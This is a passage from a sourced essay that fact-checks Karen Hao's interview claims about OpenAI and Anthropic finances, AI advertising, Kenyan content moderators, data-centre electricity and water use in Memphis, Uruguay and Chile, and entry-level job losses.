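Hao also doubted that OpenAI would ever make a profit, and it still hasn't. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts its revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so the company spent just over two dollars for every dollar it took in. A later article, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), puts the quarterly loss at $13.5 billion, perhaps because one of the figures is adjusted.

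Revenue growth then stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) of about $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at that rate. The poor reception of its latest model partly explains the stall. But one of the critical testers preferred a rival's model for coding, and if customers are leaving for better models, their departure is not a sign that models have stopped improving.

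That rival, Anthropic, shows that an AI company can make an operating profit, if only briefly. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue more than doubled by the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and that it reported its first operating profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts that profit at $974 million. In the third quarter revenue reached $17 billion, but the cost of extra computing power turned the profit into a loss.

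Anthropic has also committed $895.4 billion to computing power, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams says its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. The two companies together took in about $27 billion in one quarter, so customers clearly think they are getting something of value. But nobody yet knows whether revenue can outgrow computing costs, so Hao's doubt about profit was reasonable.

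She was less accurate about where the money comes from. She tells Marx that the business model is "ultimately ads", that this "still hasn't changed in the AI era", and that OpenAI was discussing advertisements for users who don't pay. OpenAI introduced them in February 2026, although Altman had once called advertising a last resort. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion by August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it reached $2 billion before the American holiday shopping season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday.

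Hao correctly expected the advertisements, but even the higher figure is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI's president says most of its revenue now comes from businesses. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue by charging customers for how much they use its models, and a smaller part from subscriptions. The two largest AI start-ups therefore mainly sell the product itself, although advertising still pays for much of the AI at Google and Meta.

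Her worry about surveillance could still prove justified. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as planning a renovation or looking for a job. More than a billion people use it every week, and many tell it things they wouldn't type into a search engine.

### Would there be an AI winter?

Marx asks Hao whether an "AI winter" is coming. The field has had several, when funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. Hao doesn't predict one. She says companies have invested so much that only a few industries could repay it, so the companies will naturally turn to oil and gas, defence and other lucrative industries that the public may not want to strengthen.

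No AI winter had come by December 2026. The largest source of revenue has been more ordinary than Hao expected, because Anthropic built its lead among corporate customers with coding tools. But she was right to watch defence. Mahale writes that reports linked Anthropic to the American bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 180 people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used its model Claude, but argued that the use had not crossed the company's red lines and that a human had made the final decision. Hao predicted not only that armies would want AI, but also that the need to recover investment would draw AI companies into defence. Even if the reports are correct, they don't show that this need brought Claude into the war.

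### Task-specific systems

Hao wants companies to stop trying to build what she calls "everything machines" and instead make systems for one well-defined task. She tells Marx that this would avoid the drawbacks of scale, help people understand what each system is for, and let developers work out in advance how it might fail. OpenAI researchers told her that they can't anticipate how people will misuse a general system, so they release it and fix the problems afterwards.

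Te Hiku Media's Māori speech-recognition tool, which Hao has praised, shows the appeal of building for a single task, because its likely failures are easy to list. For instance, it may wrongly transcribe an older speaker or a noisy recording. Te Hiku can check for both by running the tool on recordings that people have already transcribed. Nobody can list and check the likely failures of a chatbot this way, because it might have to draft a contract for one user and comfort a grieving teenager next.

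The Decoder reports that the AAAI researchers favoured Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out and placed in a public database, which supports Hao's view that carefully chosen data can achieve a lot. But one of the world's richest companies built it, so an empire can still control AI that has a narrow purpose.

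A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety either. The facial-recognition systems that Hao reported on in South Africa were useful for surveillance because each had only one task. AAAI mentions a more alarming case, in which researchers took software with the very narrow purpose of avoiding toxic molecules, reversed one sign, and got highly toxic molecules instead.

Her plan would also give up a lot, because someone has to foresee each task, collect the data and pay for a separate system. Tasks that are rare or unforeseen would get nothing. OpenAI's agents had to try ideas that no one had specified in advance, which is hard to do with a tool built for a known set of failures. Hao's approach is probably better for transcribing Māori radio or reading one kind of medical scan, but it is much less convincing as a replacement for general models, now that people use them for so many different things.

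## What harm to workers and communities does Hao describe, and do her figures hold?

Hao tells Marx that people have lost privacy, copyright and much else because of scaling, but she talks mostly about the workers who label data and the communities that supply data centres with power and water. She argues that both groups suffer because of how OpenAI chose to train its models.

When OpenAI made that choice, Hao says, many researchers were moving toward small, carefully cleaned datasets, which they had found could train quite powerful models. OpenAI instead scraped the English-language internet, which is far too big for people to clean. Software removes some of the worst text, but plenty gets through, and a model trained on it can reproduce it. An executive at Appen, a firm that recruits data workers for AI companies, told Hao that the industry used to clean what went into a model and now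 tries to control what comes out.

### The Kenyan workers

To control a chatbot's output, a company needs a filter that can recognize abuse. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* explains that people read passages and label them by type, a program is trained on the labels, and the program then checks the chatbot's answers before users see them. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi.

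Mophat Okinyi worked on the team that read sexual content, much of it about children. Hao first reported his story in *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023). The passages were at most two sentences long at first but later ran to five or six paragraphs, and a worker might read hundreds in a day. Okinyi didn't tell his wife what the job involved, and he grew distant from her and his stepdaughter. One evening he came home with fish for the three of them and found that his wife and stepdaughter had moved out. His wife told him she no longer understood him.

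Okinyi's wife declined to comment, and nobody can prove why their marriage ended. Sama told Perrigo in *Mophat Okinyi* that nobody had raised mental health or family problems with the company at the time and that counselling was always available. Okinyi says the counsellors asked how his day had been. His team leader, Richard Mathenge, makes the same complaint about the counselling in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. A colleague who labelled violent text told Hao he was afraid to sleep alone.

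OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of this work. TIME, which saw payslips, put the workers' take-home pay at between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while The Wall Street Journal reported $1.50 to $3.75. By those figures, the workers received between a tenth and a third of the fee. Sama says the fee also covered costs such as infrastructure, and that it used a recognised formula for a living wage. OpenAI says it didn't know how little reached the workers. It told TheWrap it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited people's exposure to explicit text and let them refuse tasks without penalty. But a company that buys work this unpleasant ought to check the workers' pay and conditions, and a lack of money doesn't explain them when the fee was $12.50 an hour.

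Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022. TIME attributes the decision to the traumatic nature of the work, but a Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the cause was a dispute over a related project. Sama has since stopped doing content moderation, and OpenAI no longer uses the firm. Okinyi helped found a union for moderators, which Perrigo reported had more than 400 members. He also helped found an organisation that teaches data workers their rights.

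The work continues elsewhere. In March 2026, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* described Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. Sama's workers also had little job security on other projects. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the firm gave notice to 1,108 people in Nairobi.

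Responsibility is also still disputed. About 200 workers have sued Sama and Meta over psychological harm, according to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. In November 2026 the campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, writes that the case tests whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed.

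### Did anyone have to do this work?

Hao tells Marx that this work is "not a necessary form of labor" and that companies need it only because they train on polluted data. In her 2023 reporting, however, she said researchers had described it to her as "persistent necessary work", because users keep finding new ways to abuse a chatbot. Both statements can be true if she means that nobody had to build a general chatbot in the first place, but that is a much bigger claim than saying cleaner data would have spared Okinyi this work.

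Cleaner training data might not have spared him. OpenAI told TIME that the Kenyan labels also helped it remove toxic text from training data, according to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. OpenAI has an interest in calling the work necessary, but its technical point is sound, because cleaning that much text takes software that can recognise abuse, and in 2021 such software learned from human labels.

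Later research suggests that Hao was too pessimistic about cleaning large datasets. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used software to remove text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the subject, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge in a similar way and found that filtering worked better as models grew. These findings support her argument that companies have a choice, but weaken her argument that scale makes the data dirty.

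Filtering the training data still doesn't make a chatbot safe. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and a chatbot trained on polite text could probably continue an abusive story that a user had started. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) even found an advantage in including toxic text when training small models. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress.

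Language models can now do much of the labelling themselves, so Hao's claim is closer to true today than it was in 2021. Somebody probably had to read some of this text then, but they could have been given shorter hours, more than $2 an hour and proper psychological help.

### Electricity and the Memphis turbines

Hao cites a McKinsey projection that the world will need to add two to six times California's annual energy use to the grid within five years. She doesn't name the report, but the numbers match McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025), which projects that AI will need between 78 and 205 gigawatts of extra data centre capacity by 2030. Running 78 gigawatts continuously for a year would use about 680 terawatt-hours, or 2.4 times the roughly 280 terawatt-hours of electricity California uses annually. Running 205 gigawatts would use 6.4 times California's total.

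The calculation is right for electricity but not for energy, because California's total energy use, including petrol and gas, is several times its electricity use. It also assumes that every data centre runs at full power all year, which none does. Gartner forecast in November 2025 that electricity use by data centres of all kinds would grow from 448 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 980 in 2030. That increase equals 1.9 times California's annual electricity use, so the bottom of Hao's range looks plausible and the top looks much too high.

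She adds that fossil fuels will supply most of the new power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that renewables would meet nearly half of the extra demand up to 2030, and coal and gas just over 40%. "Most" is therefore a bit too strong, though the fossil fuel share is large.

Hao's local example is Colossus, the supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's company xAI built to train its chatbot Grok. She tells Marx that it runs on about 35 unlicensed methane gas "power plants". These were 35 turbines at a single site, and she correctly called them turbines on Democracy Now! The Southern Environmental Law Center had counted them in aerial photographs that spring. xAI had no air permit for any of them and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The law centre estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year,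 so Hao's "thousands of tons" is at the top of the range or beyond it.

Her main point was accurate when she made it. Three weeks later, in July 2025, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that gave large turbines no general exemption for being temporary. xAI had meanwhile installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the same campaigners challenged it again.

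### Uruguay

Hao tells Marx that Montevideo was in a historic drought, with the government mixing "toxic water" into the drinking supply, when Google decided to put a data centre there. She has the order wrong, because the drought peaked in 2023, while Google announced the project and submitted it for environmental assessment in 2020 and bought the land in 2021, according to BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble*. Google had built nothing by the drought's peak, so its data centre used no water during the crisis.

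During the drought, Uruguayans learned how much water Google wanted. The environment ministry had refused to give the figure to Daniel Pena, a sociologist in Montevideo, because it considered the number a trade secret. He sued and won in March 2023. Google planned to take 7.6 million litres (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 residents use. Soon afterwards, the authorities began adding brackish water to the supply. The news site Context quotes a pensioner in a poor district who found the water foul but couldn't afford bottled water every day. Its report doesn't mention the miscarriages that Hao describes.

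Passages quoted by Masley (2025) show that the book gets this sequence right. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, is the most persistent critic of Hao's water figures. He notes the book gives readers no sense of scale. Montevideo's system supplies about 500,000 cubic metres a day, or 132 million gallons, so Google's 2 million gallons would have been 1.5% of it.

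Masley's own figure is 0.3%, because he assumes the data centre would have used only about 400,000 gallons. He suspects 2 million was an upper limit, and Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about a fifth of what their permit allowed. He may be right, but he offers no evidence from Uruguay. Even 1.5% is a small share in a normal year, though it would matter more with the reservoirs nearly empty.

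Google had abandoned this plan before Hao spoke to Marx. The ministry had refused a licence because of the water use, and Google redesigned the project in 2023. BNamericas' *Uruguay approves reformulated Google datacenter project* describes one data centre instead of two, with a third of the capacity and chillers that use air instead of water. Air cooling generally needs more electricity, and the smaller site may still use up to 560 gigawatt-hours a year. Hao's book mentions the change, but the interview does not. Residents had to go to court to find out what their government was considering, and that secrecy supports her argument better than the quantity of water does.

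### The mistake about Cerrillos

The book contains a much larger error, which Hao doesn't repeat to Marx. It concerns Google's project in the Santiago suburb of Cerrillos, which Chilean activists fought. Google told regulators that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, which is 5.33 billion litres a year.

Hao compared this with the water that people in Cerrillos used at home in 2019, which the local water authority gave in a document as 5,097,946.72 litres. The ratio of the two figures is 1,045, so she wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the suburb's 88,000 residents. But the authority had labelled cubic metres as litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. The residents had used 5.10 billion litres, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

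Masley found the mistake in November 2025 by calculating water use per person. The original figure gives each resident about 0.16 litres a day for all uses, less than a glass of water, while the corrected one gives 159 litres. Hao replied under his post that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the authority whether it had mixed up its units, but got no answer. Hao and her collaborator accepted the figure after local journalists and organisations backed it. They should have trusted the arithmetic over that backing, since nobody can live on so little water. AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* (2024) had also put the planned water use roughly level with the suburb's annual use seven months before the book came out.

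On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published the correction, took full responsibility for the error and thanked Masley. She also corrected a sentence about AI's water use worldwide. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure was for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, including water later returned. They put consumption, the part that isn't returned, usually because it evaporates, at only about 9% of withdrawal, since power stations return most of the water they take. The new text says "use" and explains that the total includes water for generating electricity.

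Masley praised her for the changes, but they still disagree about the 169 litres a second, which is the most that Google could have drawn. He thinks real use would have been about a quarter of that, by comparison with The Dalles. Hao replies that scientists haven't agreed on a discount for a site that doesn't exist yet, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish region to raise the limit at three data centres by 48%. Other figures help to place the two estimates:

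| | Billion litres a year |
|---|---|
| Municipal system serving Cerrillos and its neighbours, 2019 (Masley) | 54.1 |
| Most that Google could have drawn (Hao) | 5.3 |
| Homes in Cerrillos, 2019 (Hao) | 5.1 |
| Google's thirstiest data centre, in Iowa, 2024 (WIRED) | 3.7 |
| Masley's estimate of likely use | 1.4 |
| Google's existing campus in Chile, 2023 (BNamericas) | 0.4 |

WIRED's figure for Iowa supports Masley, because at its legal limit the Cerrillos site would have used over 40% more water than any data centre Google runs. BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter* gives a figure for the Chilean campus that also supports him, though AFP put that site's use at about a billion litres. (Masley's own annual total is wrong, because a million gallons a day is 1.4 billion litres a year, not the nearly 1.8 billion he wrote.) Hao's "could use" is accurate, but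 readers will probably take a legal maximum as a forecast unless she also tells them what similar sites use.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the discount. Google's limit was 105% of what Cerrillos households used but about 10% of what the whole municipal system supplied, and Masley's estimate is about 3% of that supply. All three percentages are correct for what they measure. WIRED calls a request for more than a suburb's entire household use "nothing to sneeze at" in a country nearly 15 years into a drought.

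Masley overcorrects when he suggests that the colonial story fails once the numbers are right. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centres' water use isn't a nationwide crisis in America but will be a big problem in places already short of water. In January 2024, a Chilean court ordered Google to revise its application. Google then switched to air cooling and later halted the project.

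### Jobs

Hao tells Marx that entry-level jobs are already disappearing. She says that when factories automated, companies promised new jobs to replace the ones they cut, but the new jobs required either more skill or less. Established workers could move up, while newcomers could not enter. She thinks the same is happening in law, finance and journalism.

Her history is roughly right, but economists usually find that automation removed jobs in the middle of the pay scale, many of which weren't entry-level. Her idea about the career ladder is still plausible. Junior lawyers learn to be senior ones partly by reading contracts, so a firm that gives that work to software saves money now but may lack experienced lawyers later.

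The evidence since the interview mostly supports her. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people whom companies never hired, which is consistent with a broken career ladder.

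It is less clear that AI caused the decline, which began five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies can have reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom were also discouraging recruitment. The Burning Glass report names AI only as a possible cause. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that even in December 2026, only a quarter of American businesses were using AI.

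Hao answers that executives cut jobs because they believe AI can do the work, whether or not it can. Her example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which she says "laid off all these workers", realised that "the AI was crap" and had to rehire them all. But Klarna's workforce shrank mainly because it didn't replace people who left. It stopped hiring in 2023, and its staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. It did lay off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, but that was before ChatGPT existed. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of customer service, and the company began recruiting some human agents again. The hiring freeze fits Hao's argument about entry-level jobs better than layoffs would, because a freeze hurts people who haven't started work yet.

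On Democracy Now! Hao said governments should push companies away from tools that replace workers and towards tools that assist them, such as software that helps a doctor diagnose cancer. She took the distinction from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The aim is sensible but may not protect beginners, since software that helps a senior lawyer read contracts twice as fast can also lead the firm not to hire a junior one.
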